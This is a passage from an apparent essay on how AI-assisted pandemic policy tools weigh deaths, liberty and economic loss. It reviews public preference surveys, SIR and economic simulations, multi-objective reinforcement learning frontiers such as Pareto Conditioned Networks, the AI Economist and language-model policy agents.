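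The respondents fell into four groups. About 36% would accept hardly any extra infections for any gain. Another 25% cared mostly about the economy and would accept infection levels of up to 16% to shorten the recovery from three years to two. About 13% would accept more than 20% infected to open in May, which is beyond the highest figure the survey showed them. The remaining 26% saw a longer closure as a benefit and strongly preferred to reopen later, whatever the level of infection.

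The most direct estimate of what people would trade for lighter restrictions comes from the UK. In *Public acceptability of non-pharmaceutical interventions to control a pandemic in the UK*, Loría-Rebolledo, Ryan and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 4,000 adults in late 2020. Respondents made eight choices between lockdowns that differed in severity (green, yellow, amber or red), length, postponed healthcare, excess deaths, job losses and their own household's spending power. People in England would accept about 3.7 more deaths per 10,000 inhabitants to have yellow restrictions instead of red ones, and people in Wales would accept about 1.7.

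We can try to convert the English figure into a price per restricted day. Four weeks of red instead of yellow means 280,000 stricter person-days for every 10,000 people, or about 75,000 per death. But the model gives red the same penalty however long it lasts, so over 12 weeks the figure rises to about 225,000 per death. If avoiding a death is worth €3 million, a stricter day costs €40 in the first case and €13 in the second. The invented country with five policies should choose A, which has no restrictions, if a day costs €40, and B, which has 30 restricted days, if it costs €13. The same survey could therefore support either choice, depending on a modelling assumption that few ministers would notice.

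English respondents also preferred yellow to green, the mildest tier, when the number of deaths was the same. They may not have believed that deaths would stay the same under looser rules, or they may have found some rules reassuring. In either case, the weight they gave a tier reflects more than the loss of liberty.

Each tier also combines limits on socialising, schooling, travel and business, so the UK survey can't be used to estimate how people value each limit separately. *Preferences for Nonpharmaceutical Interventions During the Endemic Phase of COVID-19* (Wang, Har and colleagues, 2025), a Singaporean experiment, is better designed for this purpose because it lists measures such as masks, dining limits and quarantine after travel as separate items.

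Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) asked about rights directly in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, collecting about 550,000 responses in 15 countries. Most of their questions measured agreement with statements such as "I am willing to sacrifice my own rights and freedoms" in a crisis. More than 80% of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with 61% of American and 42% of Japanese respondents.

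In one set of questions, respondents gave the minimum number of lives each policy would have to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die, for them to support it. The average was 49 for tracking the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone's. These answers resemble an exchange rate, but they are proportions, and 49 in every 100 could mean 490 lives or 49,000. An adviser can't turn them into a weight without knowing how many deaths each respondent had in mind.

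### Differences between groups and over time

In surveys by Alsan and colleagues, people with less money or education were less willing to give up rights. The poorest quarter was 14 percentage points less willing than the richest, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than White Americans, although COVID-19 hit Black communities especially hard. A national average would hide these differences, and an AI adviser that used it would protect rights less than the people with the least political power want.

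The answers also change with events. People became less willing to give up rights between March and mid-June 2020, as infections and worries about health declined. In an experiment, Alsan and colleagues showed some respondents how an epidemic grows and overwhelms hospitals. This lowered the number of lives that tracking infected people would have to save for respondents to accept it, from 49 to about 38. In a second experiment, reported in *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, the same researchers told people in five democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties, which made them less willing to sacrifice their own.

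Public opinion may have shifted further since then. Yang (2024) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to act as a medical policymaker and choose which of two harms to prevent. Respondents preferred preventing child abuse, partner violence and deaths from an economic downturn to preventing deaths from COVID-19. The questions differ too much from those in the 2020 surveys to measure any change, but a weight estimated at one time needs checking before anyone uses it later.

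### Advice under a limit on hospital pressure

Between 29 April and 4 May 2020, nearly 30,000 Dutch people advised their government on which restrictions to relax. They did so through participatory value evaluation, a method in which people allocate a limited resource among a list of measures. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) reports that 3,358 participants came from a panel chosen to match the population by age and sex, and 26,293 from an open invitation.

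Participants could pick any combination of eight relaxations, or none, as long as the total added no more than 50% to the pressure on healthcare. They saw estimates of the deaths, injuries and lost income from each one. The researchers varied these estimates between participants to calculate weights.

Most people wanted some relaxation but chose packages well below the limit. The average package added 28% in the panel and 32% in the open group, whose members wanted somewhat more relaxation. Reopening hairdressers and other close-contact jobs was the most popular choice. With average estimates of the effects, the best package under the fitted weights also reopened other businesses, except hospitality, and allowed visits between family members. With pessimistic estimates, it reopened only the close-contact jobs.

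Participants gave 100 deaths among people under 70 the same weight as 168 among older people. This is relevant to the dispute over whether to value lives or life years, but the estimate is imprecise and the true ratio could be close to one. In the earlier survey, Chorus and colleagues dropped a similar split by age because officials said it wasn't relevant to their decisions.

The type of measure mattered far more than the number of deaths attached to it. In the fitted model, raising an option's deaths among over-70s from 200 to 1,000 lowers its value by only about 4%. Reopening close-contact jobs is worth nearly five times as much as lifting all rules for people with immunity, even when the two options have identical listed effects.

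In their written explanations, many participants opposed special treatment for immune people or for the northern provinces, where infections were rare, because they wanted "unity" and not "division". Others called family visits to nursing homes a fundamental right. Neither concern was on the researchers' list of outcomes, so a weighted sum of deaths, injuries and income would have missed both. An AI adviser could include equal treatment as another outcome or as a limit on which policies are eligible, but someone has to tell it that people care about equal treatment.

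### People who refuse to trade

In 1997, the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock described "taboo trade-offs", exchanges that people find offensive even to consider, such as a life for money. Tetlock uses the term "sacred values" for values that a community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing them with ordinary goods is considered wrong. A survey cannot find the rate at which someone would trade such a value for other goods, because that person has no such rate.

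About one in five respondents in each UK nation chose the option with the fewest deaths in all eight choices. Someone picking at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. Loría-Rebolledo and colleagues suggest that these respondents may hold life sacred, may have used a shortcut to finish a tiring survey, or may put a very high weight on deaths but would accept more of them if the survey offered enough in return. The choices look the same in all three cases, and no social or economic characteristic consistently explained them.

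Chorus and colleagues tested for a taboo by adding a penalty to their model for any package with both more deaths and lower taxes than the alternative. In one version of the model, three-quarters of the sample showed this aversion, while the other quarter favoured the combination. But it was hard to separate the penalty from the ordinary weights on deaths and tax. In versions that avoided this problem, only about 10% of people showed a taboo, so the size of the group remains uncertain.

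Leaving out respondents who refuse to trade removes the people who care most about deaths, but keeping them in turns their refusal into a large but finite weight, which they would reject.

### One set of weights or a range

There is some reason to trust choice experiments. Chorus and colleagues cite a Swiss comparison in which a well-designed choice experiment matched the results of real referendums on immigration. They also told their own respondents, truthfully, that senior officials would see the results. The weights are at least better evidence of public values than a developer's guess.

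However, the UK and Dutch choice experiments made people pick one of two packages, which hides cases where people find the two incommensurable. Benavoli and colleagues' warning about forced choices therefore applies here too. Researchers could let people answer "I can't rank these" and follow up with the small-improvement test.

Even if everybody had exact weights, averaging them could produce a recommendation that few people want. If a restricted day is valued at €10, B is the best of the same five policies at the average Dutch rate of €2.3 million per death. The largest group, with 51% of the sample, would choose C at its own rate of €7.7 million, and the smallest would choose A. The remaining 29% would be almost exactly indifferent between B and C. An adviser that used the average would recommend a policy that about half the public ranks below C, without reporting any disagreement.

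A range of weights keeps the public's disagreement visible, but a survey can't set the limits of that range, because a popular weight may not be a permissible one. Parliament may decide that zero is not a reasonable weight for deaths even if a fifth of the public chooses it, and it may protect a right that most people would give up. In the Dutch exercise, about 69% of participants thought that expert advice should count for more than their own, and only 5% thought the reverse.

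Surveys are more useful to an adviser as a source of candidate weights for each group, which a parliament can accept, narrow or reject. They can also add a column for predicted public support to the frontier. Chorus and colleagues used their weights to predict that 54% of people would support one package over another, and that support would rise to 70% if the government cut lasting mental injuries from 200,000 to 20,000. A minister choosing between B and C could consider such a forecast without treating it as decisive.

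## Simulations that trace the frontier

The five policies in the invented epidemic came with forecasts of deaths and lost income. To draw a real frontier, researchers need a model of how restrictions affect the disease and a measure of what the restrictions cost. For COVID-19, economists did this with fairly simple equations, while computer scientists built systems that learn policies by trial and error.

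### A basic epidemic model with costs attached

The SIR model divides people into those who are susceptible to the disease, infected, or recovered. New infections each day are proportional to the number of infected people and to the share of the population that is still susceptible. Suppose an infected person stays infected for 18 days on average and would pass the virus to 0.106 people a day if everyone else were susceptible. Multiplying these numbers gives a reproduction number of 1.9, the average number of people each early case infects. If 10,000 people are infected, about 1,060 more catch the virus each day and 556 recover or die, so the epidemic grows. Once half the population is immune, 10,000 infected people infect only about 530 others a day, fewer than recover or die, so the population has herd immunity and the epidemic shrinks.

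Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2021) used these values for American adults in three age groups in *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model*. In their equations, a lockdown reduces contact twice, because either person at a possible meeting may be at home. The strictest population-wide lockdown they allow covers 70% of people and cuts average exposure by just over half, so new infections fall by 77%. They assume that people in lockdown produce 60% less, so this lockdown cuts output by about 42% while it lasts. They also count the lost output of infected people in isolation and the future output of people who die before retirement. In the model, a vaccine ends the epidemic after a year and a half.

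The simulations trace the frontier by repeatedly minimising the economic loss plus a penalty for each death, with a different penalty each time. The study highlights a limit on deaths and a limit on economic loss.

| Limit | Same rules for all adults | Separate rules for people aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of adults die | Loss of 25.9% of a year's GDP | Loss of 17.6% of a year's GDP |
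| Loss of at most 10% of a year's GDP | 0.72% of adults die | 0.27% of adults die |

Treating people aged 20 to 49 differently from those aged 50 to 64 improves the results very little, since the main reason for restricting either group is to protect the old.

The two uniform policies in the table lead to very different death tolls, though similar values of a life would justify them. Valuing the life of an average young adult at $3.8 million leads to the policy with 0.1% mortality, and valuing it at $2.8 million leads to the one with 0.72%. Among 241 million American adults, those rates mean about 240,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Cost-benefit studies of the American lockdowns used values from $338,000 to $10 million, so the choice between $2.8 million and $3.8 million looks minor in that literature. An adviser that makes a single recommendation could therefore multiply the death toll by seven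 by using the lower value.

Keeping a fixed value of life can also lead an adviser to accept more deaths when better policies become available. Suppose an adviser recommends the uniform policy with 0.1% mortality and then learns that it may set separate rules for the old. If it keeps the same value of life, its new recommendation has a much lower economic loss, 10.5% of GDP, but 0.26% of adults die, nearly 390,000 more people than under the uniform policy. (The article's text gives the loss as 12.8%, but its table of results gives 10.5%.) This happens because targeting has already used up the cheap ways to save lives. Avoiding one more death costs about as much as 26 average adults produce in a year between the two uniform policies in the table, and as much as 45 produce between the two targeted ones. An official who saw the frontier could instead choose the targeted policy that keeps deaths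 at 0.1% and still saves 8% of GDP.

### Why an earlier draft gave 38%

A June 2020 draft of *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model* estimated that uniform restrictions would cost 37.3% of a year's GDP if deaths were limited to 0.2% of adults. By December 2020, the paper used a stricter limit of 0.1%, yet the estimated cost had fallen to 25.9%.

Acemoglu and colleagues changed several inputs. They lowered the reproduction number from 2.4 to 1.9, citing evidence that masks and basic hygiene had cut transmission by about 20%. They lowered the productivity loss in lockdown from 70% to 60%, to match an estimate of how many Americans could work from home. They also halved the number of people infected at the start of the epidemic.

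They don't break down the effect of each change. If the lockdown had stayed the same, the new productivity figure alone would have lowered the cost from 37.3% to about 32%. The slower spread and smaller initial outbreak must explain most of the remaining fall, and must also have offset the effect of the stricter limit on deaths.

Targeting reduced the loss by about a third in both the June version, from 37.3% to 24.9%, and the final version. A minister could have relied on the comparison between the two kinds of policy, but not on the estimated loss under either.

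In the June draft, Acemoglu and colleagues also say they show a frontier instead of picking a policy because people disagree about the right value of a life and some doubt that the concept is valid.

### Who bears the loss

A fall in GDP can come from everyone losing a little or from a few people losing almost everything. *The Great Lockdown and the Big Stimulus* (Fu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference by modelling American households that vary in occupation, income and savings. Waiters and hairdressers can't work from home and tend to have little saved, while lawyers can work remotely and have more savings.

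For each person, the simulations calculate the one-off loss of savings that would be as bad as living through the pandemic and the government's response. This loss is divided by the person's monthly income and plotted against total deaths, with a band around the average to show how unequal the losses are.

| Policy | Average loss, in months of income | Range from 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
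| 2-month lockdown | 3.4 | 2.2 to 4.5 |
| 12-month lockdown | Nearly 7 | 4.5 to 8.5 |

Even without a lockdown, people lose around two months of income on average, because they react to rising deaths by going out less and working fewer hours on site. The two-month lockdown cuts deaths by about a third compared with no lockdown.

Households in the middle of the income distribution lose the most, because the poorest depend mainly on government transfers, which continue, and the richest mostly have jobs they can do at home. When Fu and colleagues add the American stimulus package of spring 2020, the average loss under the two-month lockdown falls from 3.4 to 2.7 months of income and deaths hardly change. The poorest fifth end up better off than with no lockdown and no stimulus, but the gap between households widens.

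On the frontier for lockdowns of different lengths, a weighted sum would skip much of the middle, as it skipped policy E, and jump from a short lockdown to a very long one. Short lockdowns save many lives cheaply because they stop intensive care units from overflowing. Very long ones save lives because they last until the vaccine arrives. Intermediate lockdowns last longer than hospitals need but end too soon to prevent another wave, so each life they save is expensive.

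Fu and colleagues also tested a 30% tax on social spending, such as restaurant meals, with the revenue going to workers in those industries. The tax gives a better trade-off between deaths and average losses than a lockdown, especially over long periods, but it spreads the losses much more unequally. A lockdown that looks dominated when only deaths and average losses are compared could therefore return to the frontier if inequality were added as a third measure.

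They expect officials to compare the options using their own preferences, pictured as indifference curves, which are lines joining outcomes that a person finds equally good. An official who finds two lockdowns incommensurable cannot join them with such a line.

### How a network learns a whole frontier

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward for each, and learns which actions lead to a high total. The reward is usually a single number, so someone has to fix the weights before training starts. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a vector, a list with one number for each goal. A week of restrictions might score −1,500 for hospital admissions and −40 for missed contacts per person. The weekly vectors add up to the return, which is one point on the chart.

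Reymond and colleagues used a method called a Pareto Conditioned Network, in which a single neural network learns policies for the whole frontier. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a simulated epidemic from start to finish. For each week, it records the state of the epidemic, the action it took, the number of weeks left, and the return it collected from then until the end.
2. The network trains on these records in the way that other networks learn to label photographs. The inputs are the state, the weeks left and the return that followed, and the correct answer is the action the agent took.
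3. The agent uses the retrained network to run new epidemics, adding small random changes to its actions. It stores the new records, discards the least useful old ones and trains the network again. These steps repeat many times.
4. When training ends, a user enters a desired return, and the network chooses actions that should lead to it.

Suppose an official sets a target of 20,000 admissions and 600 missed contacts per person over 17 weeks. If the first week brings 1,500 admissions and 40 missed contacts per person, the program subtracts them, and the network's target for the remaining 16 weeks becomes 18,500 admissions and 560 missed contacts per person.

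The official chooses an outcome and never has to say how many missed contacts are worth one hospital admission. Outcomes are easier to discuss in a cabinet than weights. The method can also find points on the frontier that are not optimal under any weighted sum.

### Leaving lockdown in Belgium

Reymond and colleagues applied the method to Belgium's exit from its first lockdown. Their simulator extended the SIR model with ten age groups and separate stages for mild illness, hospital, intensive care and death. Belgian experts had used the simulator to advise the government. In the simulation, the network controlled contacts from 4 May 2020, when the real lockdown ended, until the end of August. Schools closed for the holidays in July and August regardless of the network's output.

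The learned policies dominated almost all of 100 fixed policies that each kept one level of restriction throughout. In the middle of the frontier, some learned policies led to over 20,000 fewer hospital admissions than fixed policies with the same number of missed contacts, mainly because they loosened gradually and at the right time. Even the strictest learned policy started to loosen in late July, when the simulated epidemic had mostly died out. Under that policy, each person missed more than a thousand contacts in four months.

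The network also came reasonably close to the outcomes users requested. On average, its policies overshot their targets by roughly 1,000 to 3,600 admissions, depending on the simulator version.

But some of the policies on this frontier were bad. They loosened restrictions before the epidemic was over, and infections started to climb near the end of August. Because people take time to become ill enough for hospital, most of the resulting admissions would have come after the simulation stopped, so the total stayed low. Reymond and colleagues noticed the problem when they also looked at infections. The network had learned other policies with similar totals that did not end with a growing epidemic. An official who saw only the two totals could not have told these policies apart, so the chart should also show the number of people infected on the last day.

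### Vaccines, quarantine and closures

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) trained the same kind of network on a simulator they had checked against records from several countries. The agent sets closures, quarantine and vaccination on scales from 0 to 10 over 50 days. Its three goals are few infections, few deaths and a small economic impact.

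The simulations tested three priorities in a scaled-down model of the UK. When set to balance health and the economy, the agent kept all its measures below level 3. When set to stop infections quickly, it began with strict measures and eased them as cases fell. When set to protect only the economy, it imposed no measures, and infections and deaths rose several times higher. The trade-off was worse in denser places. Control cost nearly three times as much when people met 20 others a day instead of 10.

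They also simulated a measles outbreak in a community of 1,000 people. With 95% vaccinated, the outbreak died out without other measures. Controlling it caused three times as much economic loss with 80% vaccinated as with 85%.

Each day's economic impact is the closure level plus a quarantine term, which is five times the quarantine level multiplied by the ratio of infected to susceptible people. Chen and Zilka say they did not calibrate this formula to real costs. It also makes vaccination free, so an agent that prioritizes the economy could vaccinate at level 10 with no economic loss. Because vaccination prevents infections, this policy should dominate doing nothing, yet the paper shows doing nothing as the policy for the economic priority. A learned frontier contains only the best policies that training found, so users should test it against simple alternatives like this one.

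### Showing uncertainty for each choice of weights

*Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) describes a tool that covers six Chinese cities and three levels of restriction. At each decision, the tool uses the latest case counts to update its estimates of how fast the virus spreads under each level. It then finds the best policy for each of several weightings of infections against economic cost, and simulates every policy many times to show officials how uncertain each option is.

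For Beijing on 10 February 2020, the user sees each policy's expected costs and the action it recommends now. The display also shows the range of infections and economic costs in 1,000 simulated futures for three of the policies: one that suppresses the virus, one that only slows it, and one that switches restrictions on and off.

The tool can be limited to rules that people can read, such as "move to level 3 when more than a certain number of people are infectious". In the simulations, these rules did nearly as well as a neural network and generally better than several rules of thumb, such as tightening whenever new cases pass a fixed number. A readable rule seems worth the small loss in performance for an official who has to defend a decision in public.

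Wan and colleagues checked the epidemic forecasts by fitting the model to data up to day 12 and predicting cases up to day 120. The ranges, meant to contain 99% of possible outcomes, usually covered the recorded counts. But such ranges include only the uncertainty that the modellers built in. For economic cost, they multiplied each city's daily GDP by the fall in people's movement compared with 2019. The cost range reflects how much that fall varied, but not the possibility that movement is a poor guide to income. They describe this measure as an illustration and advise governments to design a better one with experts.

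They also think that data arguably can't settle the choice among the policies, and suggest putting the options to a committee or a public vote.

### XPRIZE and Project Resilience

Another line of work started at Cognizant, a technology company, with *From Prediction to Prescription* (2020). The researchers first trained a neural network, the predictor, to forecast cases from past cases and government measures. According to slides on the method hosted by ITU (2021), the United Nations telecommunications agency, such a predictor needs enough good data but no estimates of how the disease spreads.

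A second set of networks, the prescriptors, recommends measures. The researchers tested each prescriptor on the predictor, kept the best, copied them with small random changes and repeated the process. They selected for both few cases and mild measures, because selecting for few cases alone would produce prescriptors that recommend total lockdown, as IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19* explains. The process produced a set of prescriptors from which an official could pick.

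For Italy on 18 May 2020, the strictest prescriptor recommended every measure at full strength. The mildest recommended lifting them all at once, and the predicted number of cases rose sharply. Others fell in between. The experiments also suggested that long contacts matter more than casual ones.

This work led to a $500,000 competition that XPRIZE launched with Cognizant in late 2020. Teams had to predict cases and recommend measures for particular regions. More than 100 teams entered, and the 48 finalists came from 17 countries, according to XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge*.

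*Model-based Prediction and Optimal Control of Pandemics by Non-pharmaceutical Interventions* (2021) covered 235 countries and regions, using what it calls arbitrary weights for the burden of each measure. It traced a frontier between the human toll and the social and economic burden, then highlighted as a compromise the policy closest to the origin after both axes were rescaled. In the American example, this policy kept the human toll nearly as low as the strictest policy did, with a smaller social and economic burden.

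Rescaling the axes to find the point closest to zero implicitly sets an exchange rate between deaths and burden. Suppose the modeller divides each axis by its worst value. Policy P has 20% of the worst-case deaths and 50% of the worst-case burden, and policy Q has 45% and 20%. Q is closer to zero, at 0.49 against 0.54. If the modeller then halves the forecast of worst-case deaths but leaves the forecasts for P and Q unchanged, P has 40% of the worst-case deaths and Q has 90%, so P is closer, at 0.64 against 0.92.

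Project Resilience, an ITU effort to build a shared platform for such decisions, grew out of the competition and Cognizant's online demonstration, according to ITU's *Building a Decision Augmentation Platform to Address Global Issues*. The project's first working demonstration, in July 2023, dealt with land use rather than pandemics.

### What the axes measure

Each of these frontiers leaves the final choice to an official, but the researchers already decided what counts as harm, and how much it counts, when they chose the axes.

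| Simulation | Health axis | Burden axis | Example of a harm left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Adult deaths | Lost output | A retired person's loss of freedom |
| Fu and colleagues | Deaths | Loss in months of own income | Lasting illness |
| Reymond and colleagues | Hospital admissions or infections | Missed contacts | Lost wages |
| Chen and Zilka | Infections and deaths | Closure and quarantine levels | Any burden from vaccination |
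| Wan and colleagues | Infections | Lost movement, converted to GDP | Lost learning |
| *From Prediction to Prescription* | Cases | Strictness of measures | Differences in who is affected |

Suppose two plans each keep a million people away from their workplaces. The first has office staff work from home, and the second closes restaurants. If both groups normally meet ten people a day, the plans are identical on a scale of missed contacts, though restaurant staff lose their wages and office staff mostly don't. If the restaurant plan prevents slightly more infections, it dominates the office plan on Reymond and colleagues' chart, and the official never sees the office plan. If the chart measured lost income instead, both plans would be on the frontier.

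As printed, the formula for missed contacts counts lost meetings between two people who have never been infected and between two who have recovered, but not between a recovered person and someone who has never been infected. If 20% of people have recovered and the rest are still susceptible, it misses about 32% of the lost meetings. A lockdown therefore looks less burdensome after a large outbreak than before one. Reymond and colleagues call missed contacts a proxy for lost quality of life and suggest a fuller economic evaluation.

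Acemoglu and colleagues' measure assigns a low cost to confining older people. Only about 20% of Americans over 65 work, so a day of lockdown costs on average about a quarter as much for an older person as for a younger one. The targeted policy with 0.1% mortality keeps people over 65 in strict lockdown for 18 months, until the vaccine arrives. The chart omits most of what they lose. Acemoglu and colleagues also tested a version that added a lockdown cost equal to 30% of a younger adult's wage for people of every age. The best targeted policies stayed much the same, so the policy may be defensible. But an official should see 18 months of confinement for a fifth of adults in a separate column, and a court might rule that the government may not impose it at all.

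Total deaths can also hide a trade-off between age groups. The uniform and targeted policies with 0.1% mortality result in about the same number of deaths. But in a population of 241 million adults, targeting prevents about 55,000 deaths among people over 65 and adds about 50,000 among those aged 50 to 64. If officials count every death equally, targeting saves 8% of GDP with no increase in deaths. If they count years of life instead, it also causes a large loss, because the people who die are younger. The chart counts every death equally, so it doesn't show this loss.

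Counting infections instead of deaths causes the opposite error. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the virus kills 6% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of those under 50. A policy that shields the old while the young catch the disease can lead to more infections but far fewer deaths than a uniform policy. It might look dominated on a chart of infections, and the official would then lose the option that saves the most lives.

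Fu and colleagues measure losses in months of income, which is another moral choice. A loss of one month's income counts equally for someone who earns $2,000 a month and someone who earns $20,000, although the second loss is ten times as large in dollars. Months of income seem fairer to poor people than dollars, and they avoid part of Adler's objection to methods that count the rich for more, but an official who uses this measure still accepts that a month's income should count equally for everyone.

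Chen and Zilka's formula affects the shape of the curve. In their simulator, closures at level 5 reduce daily contacts from 10 to 5, and closures at level 10 reduce them to 3.3. The first five levels cost the same as the next five but remove three times as many contacts. Moderate closures will therefore tend to look like good value in any country, whatever they really cost there.

None of these charts has an axis for liberty alone. Missed contacts come closest, but they include a loss for people who would have stayed at home anyway, and they miss a ban on protests if the protesters meet their friends instead. The surveys of what the public would trade could help in choosing better measures, since Dutch participants cared about unity and family visits to nursing homes, which none of these simulations includes.

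### How model error moves the curve

Even with the right axes, the curve may be in the wrong place. In Chen and Zilka's tests, the simulated total of new cases was off by 29% for the UK, 38% for Italy and 91% for the United States. Two older kinds of simulator did much worse, with totals off by a factor of more than 150 in every country tested. Chen and Zilka's system is still too inaccurate to forecast cases, and they recommend using it to compare policies.

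Comparisons between policies are more reliable when an error affects every policy in the same way than when it concerns one measure. The gain from targeting, for example, remained when Acemoglu and colleagues used new inputs. But if a simulator overestimates how much school closures slow the virus, every policy that closes schools will look better than it should, and good alternatives may drop off the frontier. A predictor trained on past decisions is especially prone to this mistake because governments often closed schools, shops and offices within days of each other, which makes it hard to tell from case counts which closure slowed the virus.

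Simulations can also be wrong because people react to policy. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that a new testing policy could make people less careful, so a model fitted to behaviour under the old policy would predict too few infections. Fu and colleagues include some of these reactions and find that when a two-month lockdown ends and no other follows, there is a second wave as large as the first, which a simulation that stopped in the summer would have missed.

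Which policies a simulation includes can matter more than any of these errors. When Acemoglu and colleagues add more testing and isolation, and measures that keep the old apart from the young, holding mortality to 0.1% costs 4.8% of a year's GDP, compared with 17.6% for separate lockdown rules alone. If a country can expand testing in time, its officials need not debate whether to accept the 17.6% loss.

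One response to model error is to use several models. *Pandemic Resilience* (2025), from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), explores ensembles of disease models calibrated consistently across places using AI techniques. An adviser could compute the frontier under each model and mark the policies that stay on it under all of them. It should be more cautious about removing a policy than it would be with a single simulation. If B dominates D in three models but leads to more deaths than D in a fourth, the official should still see D, with a note about which assumption its place on the frontier depends on.

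## Simulations in which AI picks the policy

Many AI systems for epidemic control return one policy instead of a frontier, so someone has to settle the trade-off before the system runs. They can put a weight on each outcome, hold one outcome fixed while the system improves another, or tell a language model to balance the outcomes. Researchers usually test such a system by replaying a past epidemic in a simulator and comparing the result with the real policy.

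### Weights chosen by researchers

*Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 studies that applied reinforcement learning to infectious disease. In one of them, by Khadilkar and colleagues, a system chooses which of 100 regions to lock down. It minimises a weighted sum in which each day of lockdown in a region counts as 1.0, each infected person as 1.0 and each death as 2.5. Taken literally, these weights make one death as bad as locking down a region for two and a half days. If the researchers rescaled the quantities first, the weights are hard to interpret without knowing the scales.

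In another study, Nguyen and Prokopenko use a figure that people can argue about, the dollar value of a year of healthy life. They set it at $10,000, $50,000 or $100,000 and adjust the level of social distancing accordingly.

*On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks one of four levels of restriction for England every ten days. The system's score adds the load on intensive care to a cost assigned to each level of restriction. The researchers calibrated that cost in simulated experiments and refined it with epidemiologists. One version of the system follows a readable rule based on the number of occupied intensive care beds, and the other learns by trial and error. Over 300 simulated days, both versions put substantially less load on intensive care than the government's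 decisions did, across a range of cost settings.

### The AI Economist

The AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce, uses reinforcement learning to design economic policy. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, applied it to COVID-19 in the United States. In their simulation, 51 agents set the strictness of restrictions in the states and Washington, D.C., and a federal agent sets direct payments to residents. Each agent maximises

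α × health index + (1 − α) × economic index

where α is the weight on health. The health index depends on deaths. It is 0 if a state stays fully open and 1 if it closes as much as possible, and the economic index runs the other way.

The researchers didn't ask anyone for α. They inferred it from what governments did in 2020, in three steps:

1. They simulated the real policy, a fully open one and a fully closed one.
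2. They drew a curve from the open outcome to the closed one that passes through the real outcome, and treated it as the frontier.
3. They chose the α that makes the real outcome the best point on that curve.

Suppose a state's real policy scored 0.6 on health and 0.7 on the economy. The curve E = (1 − H)^x passes through this point if x is about 0.39. At that point, a small gain in the health score lowers the economic score by 0.68 times that gain. The state's choice is optimal only if α/(1 − α) is also 0.68, so α is about 0.41.

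This method assumes that the real policies were on the frontier. But the study's main result is that the AI found policies that score better under the same weights, so the real ones were not on the frontier. Under this method, a governor who valued lives highly but misjudged the disease would look like one who cared less about deaths. Trott and colleagues say they inferred the weights to make the comparison easier, and that anyone using such a system in future should specify the priorities first.

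The AI policies raised the federal score by 4.7% and improved the scores of 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. They were stricter at the start and loosened sooner. Deaths fell considerably, but average unemployment rose. The federal agent paid out only $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality, or about $110 per person instead of $1,900. The simulation treats everyone in a state alike, so it can't show how the smaller payments would have affected a waiter who had lost their job. When the researchers quadrupled the weight the federal agent gave to health relative to the economy, it paid out $4.4 trillion.

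The economic index also understates the economic harm of long closures. In the simulation, unemployment responds to changes in strictness, and the effect of each change fades with time, so a closure that stays in place eventually has no effect on unemployment. Neither index includes the loss of liberty.

Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* states that the simulation is not meant to inform real policy, because the data may hide effects on vulnerable groups and no simulation yet captures everything that matters. Before releasing the work, the company commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility. The assessment warned that officials could rely too much on a simulation because it looks precise, and that they could adjust the settings until it produced the policy they already wanted. Trott and colleagues also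 caution that they trained the policies on data from the whole of 2020, which nobody had in March of that year.

To limit misuse, Salesforce did not let visitors to its public website adjust the trade-offs. This is a reasonable precaution with such a rough model, but it removes the easiest way for a citizen to find out how much the recommended policy depends on α. The paper does report outcomes under many weights.

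### Rescheduling travel between states

In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues gave each US state its own language model and instructed it to slow the spread of disease. The models can decide when people travel from one state to another, but they cannot reduce the total number who travel over the planning period. If 80,000 people would go from one state to another over eight weeks, the model might allow 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth.

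Across states, simulated infections between April and December 2020 were 39.0% lower than in the historical record, and deaths were 27.0% lower. In a smaller experiment with five states, infections were 25.7% lower and deaths 34.0% lower. The largest experiment covered 20 states. The effects are surprisingly large for a policy that cancels no trips and changes nothing inside any state.

Keeping total travel fixed is meant to protect the economy, but a trip in week six is a poor substitute for one in week one if the traveller wants to attend a funeral or start a job. Shi and colleagues measure infections, deaths and how evenly the states benefit, but not how delays harm travellers, and they don't count a weekly quota on entering a state as a loss of liberty.

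They also tested a policy that halves travel from one high-risk state for two weeks. It cut infections by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, but raised them by over 10% in Arizona and Virginia, because the blocked travellers went elsewhere. Their measure of evenness counts a state that ends up worse off as having a gain of zero, so an official who relied on it alone wouldn't see the harm in Arizona.

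### Proposals from a language model, tested in a learned epidemic

In EpiWorld, a language model makes proposals and a second model tests them. Memon and colleagues gave the system the goal of minimising hospitalisations over eight weeks. After each batch of simulated epidemics, it stores lessons about how different kinds of state responded and uses them in later decisions.

Compared with historical policy, EpiWorld reduced hospitalisations by 22% in a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, 33% in simulated influenza and 59% in a test on US data from the Omicron wave. The paper's abstract also reports an average reduction of about 16% across six language models, but this compares each model with the same model working without the lessons or other tools, not with historical policy.

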